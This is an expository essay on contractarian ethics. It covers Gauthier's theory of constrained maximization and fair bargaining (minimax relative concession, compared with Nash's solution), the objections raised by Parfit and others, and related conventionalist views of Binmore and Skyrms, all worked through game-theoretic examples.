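# Morality as mutual advantage in Gauthier, Binmore and Skyrms

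## The idea that morality solves problems of cooperation

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms get their force from agreement among agents who each seek their own advantage. People who live near one another can do each other great harm, but they can also produce far more together than apart. Each can therefore gain from rules against theft, violence and broken promises if the others follow them too. In its strongest form, the view holds that moral rules simply are the mutually advantageous solutions to problems of cooperation. An arrangement is mutually advantageous when every party does better under it than without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes and names David Gauthier as its most prominent modern defender.

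The identity claim is stronger than the claim that morality is useful. Almost anyone would grant that promise-keeping helps a society to run. The identity claim adds that the wrongness of breaking a promise consists only in violating a rule that self-interested people all do better by having.

The idea appeals largely because it assumes so little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians doubt that either divine will or an ideal of human nature can ground morality. They also don't need objective values that people must detect, or any prior concern for others. Few contractarians claim that real people are indifferent to one another. They assume indifference as a test, because if even indifferent agents have reason to accept moral rules, that reason does not depend on affection. Gauthier's stated aim, quoted in Moehler's *Contractarianism*, was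 to derive morality as a "rational constraint from the non-moral premisses of rational choice".

### From Glaucon to Hume

The idea is old, and so is the main worry about it. In *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon report a common opinion that people would like to wrong others and get away with it, but fear being wronged even more. Since most cannot do the first without suffering the second, they agree to have neither. Justice is then a compromise between the best life and the worst. Glaucon illustrates this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes its wearer invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. On this view, nobody with such a ring would stay just. Hobbes gives the same worry to the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it pays. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes replies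 that nobody survives without confederates, and that confederates accept a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, so it is unreasonable to stake one's life on their mistakes. David Hume also based justice on mutual advantage, but without a contract. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he argues that the rules of property rest on "a general sense of common interest" that grows slowly out of experience, as languages and money do. He compares this to the way two men rowing a boat keep time without having promised to.

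Hobbes's answer depends on the chance of discovery, so it gives someone who really has Gyges's ring little reason to be moral. Gauthier tries to provide a stronger reason.

Hume also asked when rules of justice are useful. In *Of Justice*, he imagines a world so abundant that everyone has more than enough, and finds no use there for "mine" and "yours"; people already treat air this way. Perfect benevolence would also make such rules unnecessary, because nobody needs to bind a neighbour who already wants to help. At the other extreme, shipwrecked sailors may seize whatever keeps them alive, and a decent person who falls among ruffians may take up any sword at hand. Rules of justice are both possible and necessary between these extremes, under what John Rawls, following Hume, called the circumstances of justice: moderate scarcity, limited generosity, and something to gain from cooperating.

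These cases are most convincing for property. It is much less clear that abundance would make a rule against cruelty pointless, and Hume did not say it would. His claim is about justice and leaves humanity and kindness as separate virtues, so the identity claim is broader than his argument.

### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism is easily confused with contractualism, a closely related view that descends from Kant and holds that moral norms are those that people could justify to each person as an equal. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they own. Since they might turn out to be anyone, even self-interested choosers have to take account of everyone.

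Rawls also calls society "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage" in *A Theory of Justice*, so the phrase alone does not distinguish contractarians from contractualists. The two views differ on why the parties care about justifying themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification for a contractarian is a way to get others to do what serves one's own interests. A contractualist wants to be able to justify an action to others for its own sake.

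Suppose two farmers are negotiating over a shared well, and one could survive a drought alone while the other could not. In a plain contractarian bargain, the second farmer's desperation is a weakness, because that farmer has more to lose if the talks fail. For a contractualist, the second farmer can offer that desperation to the first as a reason, perhaps a decisive one, for better terms. Contractarians can soften their result by limiting what may count as a starting point for the bargain, as Gauthier does, but they must justify the limit without presupposing morality.

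### The vocabulary of games

Game theory gives these disputes an exact form. It studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

*Utility* is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of game theory in 1944, derived these numbers from preferences among lotteries. If someone is indifferent between a pear for certain and a coin toss between an apple and nothing, then the pear's utility for that person is halfway between that of nothing and that of the apple. Utility can reflect anything the person cares about, including other people. Because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, a utility of 2 for one person need not be the same amount of good as a utility of 2 for another. A theory of fair shares must either avoid comparing utilities between people or supply a way to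 compare them.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, so no party will accept a bargain that gives them less. An equilibrium is stable but may be inefficient, and both equilibria and efficient outcomes may be unfair.

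### Three model games

The best-known example of an inefficient equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates the first experiment with it to early 1950, when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times; Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. The same encyclopedia's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) retells Edna Ullmann-Margalit's version, in which two soldiers are at their mortars as the enemy advances. If both stay, they halt the attack but will probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one flees, the one who flees escapes and the other dies. In each cell of the table, the first number is Soldier 1's payoff and the second is Soldier 2's.

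| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each soldier does better by fleeing, whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other stays and 1 rather than 0 if the other flees. So both flee and get 1, though both would have got 2 by staying. A promise to stay does not help by itself, because each soldier has the same reason to break it as he had to flee. The Prisoner's Dilemma represents the problem of *keeping agreements*. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that moral norms hold people to such agreements, as chains would hold the soldiers to their mortars.

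In the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story of Rousseau's, nobody is tempted to cheat a reliable partner. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses these payoffs:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria here, since each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Both do better if they hunt stag together, but hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to hunt either animal expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Stag becomes the better bet only when the chance that the other will join in exceeds three in four. The problem is whether to trust the other hunter. Hume's rowers face the same problem, since one who rows alone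 wastes the effort.

Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 4 and 1 when one player exploits the other, and supposes that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Each player either always defects or follows a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two trigger players can expect 7.5 each, while a constant defector gets only 7 against a trigger player. But a trigger player gets only 4 against a constant defector, while two constant defectors get 5 each. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated game a Stag Hunt. Skyrms reads Hobbes's reply to the Foole as saying that the Foole reasons correctly about the wrong game because he leaves out the future. Repetition does not make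 cooperation certain, however. If another round is likely enough, exploiting a trigger player is no longer tempting, but each player still has to trust the other to cooperate. With these payoffs, exploiting a trigger player is still the better choice when the chance of another round is below one half.

Even people who trust each other completely may quarrel over who gets what. In the division game, two players each demand a share of a good. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. With three possible demands the payoffs are:

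| | Player 2 asks 1/3 | Player 2 asks 1/2 | Player 2 asks 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 asks 1/3** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| **Player 1 asks 1/2** | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 asks 2/3** | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is the problem of *sharing gains*. Equal halves are an equilibrium, but so is a split of one third and two thirds, in either direction. A player who expects the other to insist on two thirds does best to ask for one third, since asking for more would yield nothing. All three equilibria are efficient and better than no deal, so neither self-interest nor efficiency picks out the equal one. Anyone who thinks that morality favours equal halves, and that morality is mutual advantage, has to explain where the preference comes from.

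### Ann and Ben

The running example is a small game that contains two of these problems. Ann and Ben each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to take or to give. Whoever takes gets 1. If Ann gives, Ben gets 2, and if Ben gives, Ann gets 3. Pairs of payoffs list Ann's first.

| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

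Ann and Ben each do better by 1 if they take, whatever the other does. So both take, which is the game's only equilibrium, and each ends up with 1. Both would prefer the payoffs of 3 and 2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal stakes.

Giving for certain is not the only way to improve on 1 and 1. Ann and Ben might agree on lotteries, with Ann giving with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*. Their expected payoffs are then:

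- Ann: 1 − *a* + 3*b*
- Ben: 1 − *b* + 2*a*

Ann beats her disagreement payoff of 1 whenever 3*b* is greater than *a*, and Ben beats his whenever 2*a* is greater than *b*. Many pairs of lotteries satisfy both conditions. If each gives half the time, for instance, they can expect 2 and 1.5. That still wastes something, because both do better when both give for certain. An outcome here is efficient only if at least one of them gives for certain, which leaves the following range:

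| Ann gives | Ben gives | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1/3 of the time | 1 | 2⅔ |
| always | always | 3 | 2 |
| half the time | always | 3½ | 1 |

The first and last rows mark the limits. In the first, Ben gets all the benefit of the agreement and Ann is no better off than without one. In the last, Ann gets all the benefit and Ben is no better off. Every efficient outcome that benefits both lies between these limits, on the line from the first row through the second to the third. An outcome outside them can be efficient and still unacceptable. If Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 0, for example, Ben would have done better to refuse the agreement.

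Ann and Ben therefore have to settle on a point along that line, and then each has to keep to the agreement even though taking would bring a higher payoff. If both always give, Ann's payoff rises by 2 and Ben's by only 1, so Ben could reasonably ask that Ann always give and he give a little less often.

### Three theories

Gauthier, a philosopher, addresses both problems in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that rational agents would agree on fair terms and then keep to them with others whom they expect to do the same, even when they would gain more by cheating. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because even if Ann were certain that Ben would give, she would get 4 by taking and only 3 by giving. Gauthier keeps these payoffs and revises the theory of how it is rational to act given them.

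Ken Binmore, an economist, thinks such a revision is a mistake. He looks for morality among the equilibria of the repeated game that people play throughout their lives, and argues that norms of fairness evolved as a way of choosing one equilibrium from the many. In *Natural Justice*, he argues that an arrangement that requires people to act against their own interests is unstable and sooner or later gives way to another.

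Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, asks how a population could arrive at stag hunting or equal division without anyone designing the arrangement or bargaining over it. In his models, strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs. Moehler classes Binmore and Skyrms as conventionalists in the tradition of Hume and reserves "contractarianism" for the tradition from Hobbes to Gauthier, though the broader use of the word covers Binmore and Skyrms too. Skyrms offers explanations and does not claim that his models show what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about how far such models can support Gauthier: explaining why fair division would evolve does not yet give any particular person a reason to think it rational to divide fairly.

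## Gauthier's argument that rational agents keep agreements

Even if Ann and Ben agree that both will give, each still does better by taking. So it can be rational to make an agreement but irrational to keep it, which is known as the compliance problem. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes those who break covenants. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) calls this a political answer to the Foole and says that Gauthier wanted a moral one, in which people hold themselves to their agreements. Gauthier says in the lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* that he aims to derive morality from rational choice, whereas Rawls used rational choice to characterize justice.

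The argument of *Morals by Agreement* has four steps:

1. People can partly see one another's dispositions, so a person who is ready to cheat will sometimes look like one.
2. People who seem reliable get into profitable arrangements that others close to known cheats.
3. Being admitted is worth more than the chances to cheat that a reliable person passes up, so it is rational to be reliable.
4. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself costs more than the alternative.

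### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

A straightforward maximizer always takes the act that gives her the most utility, given what the others do, and so keeps a promise only when keeping it is that act. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer, which has two clauses. First, she is conditionally disposed to follow joint plans that, if everyone followed them, would give her an expected utility at least as high as if everyone pursued an individual strategy, and close to what she would get from a fair bargain. (The next section explains Gauthier's formula for fair bargains.) Second, she acts on this disposition when she expects more utility from doing so than she would get if everyone pursued an individual strategy, after allowing for the chance that the others will not do their part.

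As a constrained maximizer, Ann compares cooperating with what would happen if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by cheating. If she gives, she gets 3 when Ben gives and 0 when he takes. If they both take, she gets 1. So she gives whenever she thinks the chance that Ben will give is above one third. Ben gets only 2 from cooperation, so he gives only when he thinks the chance that Ann will give is above one half. Below these thresholds, each of them takes, as a straightforward maximizer would. If they compared giving with cheating instead, neither would ever give.

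A constrained maximizer also differs from a straightforward maximizer who takes the long view. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both may play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the last round of a finite series, when there are no later rounds to protect, the constrained maximizer still cooperates with a partner she expects to be like herself, while the straightforward maximizer does not.

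The requirement that the terms be nearly fair is meant to protect her. Gauthier calls someone "broadly compliant" if they would go along with any plan that beats no cooperation at all. If Ben were like that, Ann could offer to give slightly more than half the time while he always gives, which would leave him barely above 1 and her near 3½. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier regards such a person as an easy target and holds that, among equally rational people, it is rational to comply only with plans that are nearly fair and efficient, which is "narrow" compliance.

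### How well people must read one another

Gauthier begins with the simple case, in which everyone can see everyone else's disposition. No one then cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so Ben can expect only 1 from each encounter if he is one. If he is instead a constrained maximizer, and a share *r* of the population are too, he can expect 2 from a fraction *r* of his encounters and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + *r*. Becoming a constrained maximizer therefore helps him if there is at least one other in the population, and never hurts him.

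People are not transparent, and Derek Parfit objected that it would be even better to look trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied by treating people as translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. As Koons (1994) puts it, other people are more likely to take me for a constrained maximizer if I am one. Whether this answers Parfit's objection depends on how much more likely they are to do so.

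To find out, set the payoff for being exploited at 0 and the payoff for exploiting someone at 1. Between these lie *u′*, the payoff when nobody cooperates, and *u″*, the larger payoff when both do. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for a cooperator and be exploited. In every other encounter both parties get *u′*. The two types can then expect:

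- Constrained maximizer: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- Straightforward maximizer: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The constrained maximizer gains from successful cooperation with her own kind and loses when a cheat fools her. The straightforward maximizer gains from fooling people and otherwise gets the payoff of no cooperation. Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

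*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′* / [*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term on the right compares the exploiter's gain with the cooperator's gain. The second accounts for the cooperator's losses to cheats and grows as cheats become more common.

Ben's possible payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Dividing them by 3 gives *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3, and the condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times as likely. Even if constrained maximizers always recognized each other, the condition would hold only if cheats fooled them in fewer than one encounter in eleven.

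Ann's payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and for her the condition is *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*). In the evenly divided population, she needs a ratio above 2 and Ben needs one above 3. If the actual ratio were 2.5, she would do better as a constrained maximizer and he would do better as a straightforward one, although both are equally rational and equally good judges of character. So the argument gives people who gain less from cooperation less reason to be moral.

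Gauthier had earlier written as though any chance at all of cooperating would favour constraint. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by requiring the chance to be large enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. The article also adds a condition missing from the formula, that how well each player can detect dispositions must be common knowledge. Everyone must know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

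### Two stable populations

Let constrained maximizers recognize each other two times in three, and let a cheat fool them one time in five. Someone with Ben's payoffs can then expect the following:

| Share of constrained maximizers | If Ben is constrained | If Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| one tenth | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| three sevenths | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| one half | 1.23 | 1.20 |
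| nine tenths | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| all | 1.67 | 1.40 |

Gauthier holds that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable. With these numbers he is right, because anyone who switched would do worse. But a population of straightforward maximizers is also stable, so the choice of disposition has two equilibria, with a tipping point at three sevenths. Two such equilibria exist for any fixed *p* and *q*, provided that cheats sometimes succeed and *p*/*q* is greater than the first term of the condition (2 for Ben). If *p*/*q* is below 2, Ben does better as a straightforward maximizer however many others are constrained.

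This choice has the same structure as the Stag Hunt, except that people choose dispositions instead of hunting plans. Gauthier set out to solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, but letting people choose dispositions turns it into a problem of equilibrium selection. His argument gives people who already live among cooperators a reason to remain cooperators. It gives no such reason to a lone cooperator among cheats, and it does not explain how the first three sevenths of the population became constrained maximizers.

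The tipping point can move because *p* and *q* depend on skill. Uzan-Milofsky notes that Gauthier thinks it rational to get better at spotting dispositions, which raises *p* and makes constraint worthwhile in less cooperative populations. That seems right, but cheats have just as much reason to get better at disguise, and the argument doesn't show which side will win.

The model also has agents interact in pairs, which makes it easy to exclude cheats. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of runners who have agreed not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of doping cannot dope against that rival and stay clean against the others. Nor can a society easily stop a tax-dodger from using a lighthouse, and a system for doing so would cost something, as Hobbes's sovereign does. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel gives a three-person example in which cooperation survives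 without any exclusion. One player, Level, never cooperates, but Row and Column do, and Row expects a payoff of 3. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would stop cooperating too, and Row would get only 2. Row does better by staying constrained because Column's constraint depends on Row's. But Level free-rides on both of them, and the example does not show that Level ought to cooperate.

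### When everyone is choosing

In the table, the share of constrained maximizers is fixed. Sobel objects that a person's disposition may affect the dispositions of others, in which case nobody can choose a disposition while holding everyone else's fixed. Mintoff adds that Gauthier is inconsistent, because his agents expect others to respond to them when they choose acts but not when they choose dispositions. Gauthier calls the choice of a disposition only a "heuristic device" and says that what matters is whether having the disposition maximizes utility. Mintoff replies that the difficulty remains, because the value of having a disposition also depends on which dispositions others have.

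Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the translucency argument can work for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. But when two rational actors face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This seriously limits the argument, because Gauthier wanted to show what rational people would do among other rational people.

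Two constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate even if each knows the other's disposition. Ann will give if she expects Ben to give, and Ben will give if he expects Ann to. Even though both know this, neither is sure to give, because each may be waiting for the other. Mintoff considers defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, but that is circular, because we would already need to know who they are. He also discusses Richmond Campbell's solution, which is to define a constrained maximizer independently, as someone who would return cooperation when moving second and having seen the other cooperate. Ann can look for that trait in Ben without first working out what he thinks of her.

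Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2014) uses visibility differently. A player in their model believes that if he switches from cooperating to defecting, the other may notice in time and switch too. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will give with chance *β*, and that he would detect a switch by her with chance *α*. She expects 3*β* from giving and 1 + 3*β*(1 − *α*) from taking, so giving is better when 3*αβ* > 1. Ann then needs no special theory of rationality, because giving is her best act. But this result depends on Ben being able to notice her switch before he makes his own choice. Gauthier's argument is meant to cover the harder case, in which Ben has already given and Ann could still take.

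### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if it is advantageous to be a constrained maximizer, Gauthier still has to show that Ann acts rationally when she gives even though she could have had more by taking. In his revised theory of rationality, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. The philosopher Stephen Darwall explains that Gauthier concludes that constrained maximization is the correct theory of how to act, not merely that it is rational to be disposed to believe in it.

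In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit grants that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that acting on it must then be rational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's characters. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, which should make threatening pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim had every reason to become a threat-ignorer, so by Gauthier's principle it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first wrote "We are unmoved" and accepted this conclusion.

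Gauthier later weakened his principle, saying that nobody need stick to a disposition that has turned out not to make life go better. In Parfit's revised story, ignoring threats once saved the victim's life, so the disposition has been worth having on the whole. A rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut now would soon bring freedom. By the weakened principle, it is still rational to refuse. Gauthier could weaken it again and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. That would let the victim give in and live. But it would also let Ann break a promise to Ben when she could do so quickly and in secret, since being trustworthy helps her while they are negotiating but may only disadvantage her once he has given.

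In another of Parfit's cases, which he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, which is rational because threats then no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and is already convinced. The mad acts now do only harm, but Gauthier's principle still makes them rational because they result from an advantageous state. It is hard to see how anyone could accept that burning the manuscripts is rational.

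Gauthier also had direct arguments for the principle. One starts from the ordinary view that a rational act is the one best for the agent. People would do better if they came to believe Gauthier's view instead, so by the ordinary view it is rational to switch. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's reply. The two views conflict, so if the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Gauthier himself conceded that a useful belief need not be true when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality.

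Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently call the retaliation irrational. David Lewis agreed that the intention to retaliate might be rational but denied that carrying it out would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. The intention deters the enemy, and the act is an unwelcome side-effect of having it. Likewise, Ann's readiness to give got her into the agreement, and her giving is an unwelcome side-effect of that readiness.

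### What kind of thing is the disposition?

*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) argues that Gauthier's claims about constrained maximizers are inconsistent. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes Ann give regardless of what she wants at the time. It would then constrain her, but her giving would be neither fully voluntary nor rational. Or the disposition might be a new preference, in which case Ann has come to care about keeping faith with people who keep faith with her. She would then give freely and rationally, because giving is what she now most wants, but nothing would be constraining her.

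The preference reading seems more believable, and MacIntosh prefers it, but it changes the game. Ann loses 1 by giving when her partner gives, so if keeping faith is worth more than 1 to her, the numbers in her Prisoner's Dilemma no longer represent her preferences. McClennen's alternative, resolute choice, is similar. A resolute agent makes a plan and then prefers the acts that carry it out. She therefore never acts against her preferences among the acts open to her, though she may pass up an outcome she would prefer if she considered it apart from the plan. McClennen admits that "constrained maximizer" may be a misleading name for her.

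Binmore doubts that people can commit themselves inwardly as Gauthier's argument requires, and he asks for evidence that a resolution made today will hold tomorrow even when they would clearly gain by breaking it. People do keep promises when nobody is watching, but habit, affection or fear of being found out could explain that just as well. A preference for keeping promises could also explain it, but then people who keep them are maximizing in the ordinary way.

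### Gauthier's revisions

Parfit's examples are most damaging when the disposition concerns threats, and he admits that talk of commitment has some appeal when a person has gained from being trustworthy. Gauthier tries to use that difference in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). MacIntosh (2013) explains the change in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. In the old theory, if forming an intention benefited the person, it was rational to form it and, for that reason alone, to act on it. In the new one, people must expect that carrying out the intention will leave them better off than if they had never formed it, and must still expect this when they act.

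Suppose Ann moves first and will give only if she sees that Ben means to give in return. Ben forms the intention, Ann gives, and Ben then gives and gets 2. He could have had 3 by taking, but without the intention Ann would have taken and he would have had 1. Keeping his word is rational because he still does better than if he had never formed the intention. Retaliating after a nuclear attack is not rational by the same test, because it leaves the retaliator worse off than if he had never made the threat.

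The new theory also rules out some agreements that look sensible. MacIntosh describes a partner who is 80 per cent likely to cooperate first if you guarantee that you will cooperate second. With Ben's payoffs, that commitment is worth 1.6 on average, against 1 without it. But one time in five Ann will take, and Ben will still be bound to give, leaving him with nothing. Because carrying out the intention would make him worse off in that case, the new theory does not allow him to form it, and he loses the better gamble. Gauthier accepted this result. MacIntosh thinks that neither theory can make cooperation rational as long as Ann and Ben keep their original aims. In his own theory, they should first come to care more about keeping promises than about those aims, whenever this change would have served the original aims.

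Uzan-Milofsky reports that during the 1990s Gauthier came to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong starting point, and that a theory of cooperation should solve an assurance game, which has the structure of a Stag Hunt. He also moved away from the language of maximizing, and in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) he gives up the idea that rational people look for the best reply to what others do. He argues that when equilibrium and efficiency conflict, the rational outcome is a Pareto-efficient one, which people reach by cooperating in an agreed plan. A review of his collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, quotes him calling the orthodox theory of rational choice "mistaken". He no longer has to infer that an act is rational from the benefits of a disposition, so Parfit's examples against that inference no longer apply. On the new view, Ann gives because giving is her part in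 an efficient plan that Ben is also following.

Browne (2017), in *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization*, argues that this leaves Gauthier with two bad options. If cooperation is rational because it benefits the group, Gauthier has not given Ann a reason of her own to cooperate, which was the point of his project. If he avoids appealing to the group, he cannot explain why defecting is not also rational. The outcome in which Ann takes while Ben gives is Pareto-efficient too, so efficiency alone does not rule out her cheating him. Gauthier answers that a social contract sets the terms of cooperation, and Ben would have refused terms that allowed this outcome. That answer excludes the outcome only if Ann already has reason to respect the terms, and it does not settle which of the many efficient outcomes that benefit them both the contract should pick.

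## Gauthier's account of fair terms and a fair starting point

Gauthier argues that the contract should contain the terms that rational people would reach if they bargained over how to cooperate. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier 1979) illustrates the problem with several factories that all discharge waste into the air. Together they would save money by stopping, but those that suffer little from the waste would lose money unless the others paid them. Many payment schedules would leave every factory better off, and the owners have to agree on one.

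Gauthier asks what people would agree to in an imaginary bargain, not what they have agreed to. In the lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he adds two conditions. People choose their principles before any society exists and bring only their natural assets, so nobody can exploit wealth or rank conferred by existing institutions. An ideally rational self also bargains for each person, so skill at haggling makes no difference. The parties still know exactly who they are. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, nobody can tell their own position from anyone else's, so nobody has anything to bargain with and one person could choose for all. Gauthier wants terms that each person could accept while knowing their own talents and interests. He expects these terms to require truth-telling, promise-keeping and gratitude, but not everything in traditional morality, which he suspects may be a "ragbag of views".

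### Minimax relative concession

Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement*, has each bargainer start with a claim and then offer concessions. Each claims the most they could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. Ann therefore claims 3½ and Ben claims 2⅔. They can't both have what they claim, so at least one must give something up. Gauthier measures a concession as a share of what that person stood to gain:

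relative concession = (claim − what the person accepts) / (claim − disagreement payoff)

A person's relative concession is the share of their claimed gain over the disagreement payoff that they give up. It ranges from 0, if they get their whole claim, to 1, if they get no more than their disagreement payoff. The principle of minimax relative concession is to choose the agreement in which the largest concession anyone makes is as small as possible.

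From the disagreement point of 1 each, Ann can gain at most 5/2 and Ben at most 5/3. If both always give, they get 3 and 2, so Ann concedes one fifth and Ben two fifths. Ben can reduce his concession by giving less often, which increases Ann's. The concessions are equal at one third, when Ann always gives and Ben gives eight times out of nine. Ann then gets 8/3 and Ben gets 19/9. At any other efficient outcome, one of them concedes more than a third.

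For two parties, this is the same as the solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, as Gauthier acknowledges. Their rule gives each party the same proportion, here two thirds, of their largest possible gain. With three or more parties, equal proportions can be wasteful, because one person could sometimes have more without leaving the others with less. Gauthier's rule limits only the largest concession, so it allows that person to have more.

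A relative concession is a ratio, so the units of utility cancel out. Gauthier therefore avoids comparing utilities between people, as he would have to under a rule of equal gains (the egalitarian solution, discussed in connection with Binmore).

### Nash's solution

John Nash had proposed a different rule in 1950. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains.

| | Ann gets | Ben gets | Product of gains | Ann concedes | Ben concedes |
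|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 8/3 | 19/9 | 1.85 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Nash** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

Both solutions are efficient, do not depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured, and are symmetric, which means that parties in exactly matching positions get matching payoffs. They differ over an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains informally that, under this axiom, if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the choice should not change.

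Nash's solution satisfies this axiom, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not. If a new rule prevents Ann from getting more than 3, Nash's solution stays at 3 and 2. But Ann's largest possible gain falls from 5/2 to 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 2.43 instead of 2.67, even though the rule only removes outcomes that she was never going to get.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. If new options let Ben have at least as much as before at every payoff Ann might get, and her best possible payoff is unchanged, then Ben should not end up with less. Nash's solution can break this rule. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose only among the payoff pairs (1, 2⅔), (2, 2⅓) and (3½, 1), where Ann's payoff comes first, or draw lots among them. Nash's solution then gives Ben about 2.11. If they later discover that they can also both give every time, the options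 improve for Ben in this way, yet Nash's solution cuts his payoff to 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises his payoff from about 1.95 to 2.11.

### Does reason favour one rule?

Gauthier's argument for his principle assumes that everyone is equally rational. Ann and Ben have reason to reach some agreement, and in any agreement at least one of them must concede a third or more. A policy that is rational for one person is rational for all, so if it were irrational for Ben to concede a third, it would be irrational for anyone, and no agreement would be possible. It is therefore rational to concede a third when necessary, but never more than necessary. Gauthier adds that the result is fair. A person's share of their possible gain and their relative concession add up to 1, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest share. If Ann held out for 3, she would profit at Ben's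 expense, because he would have to accept a smaller share than anyone needs to.

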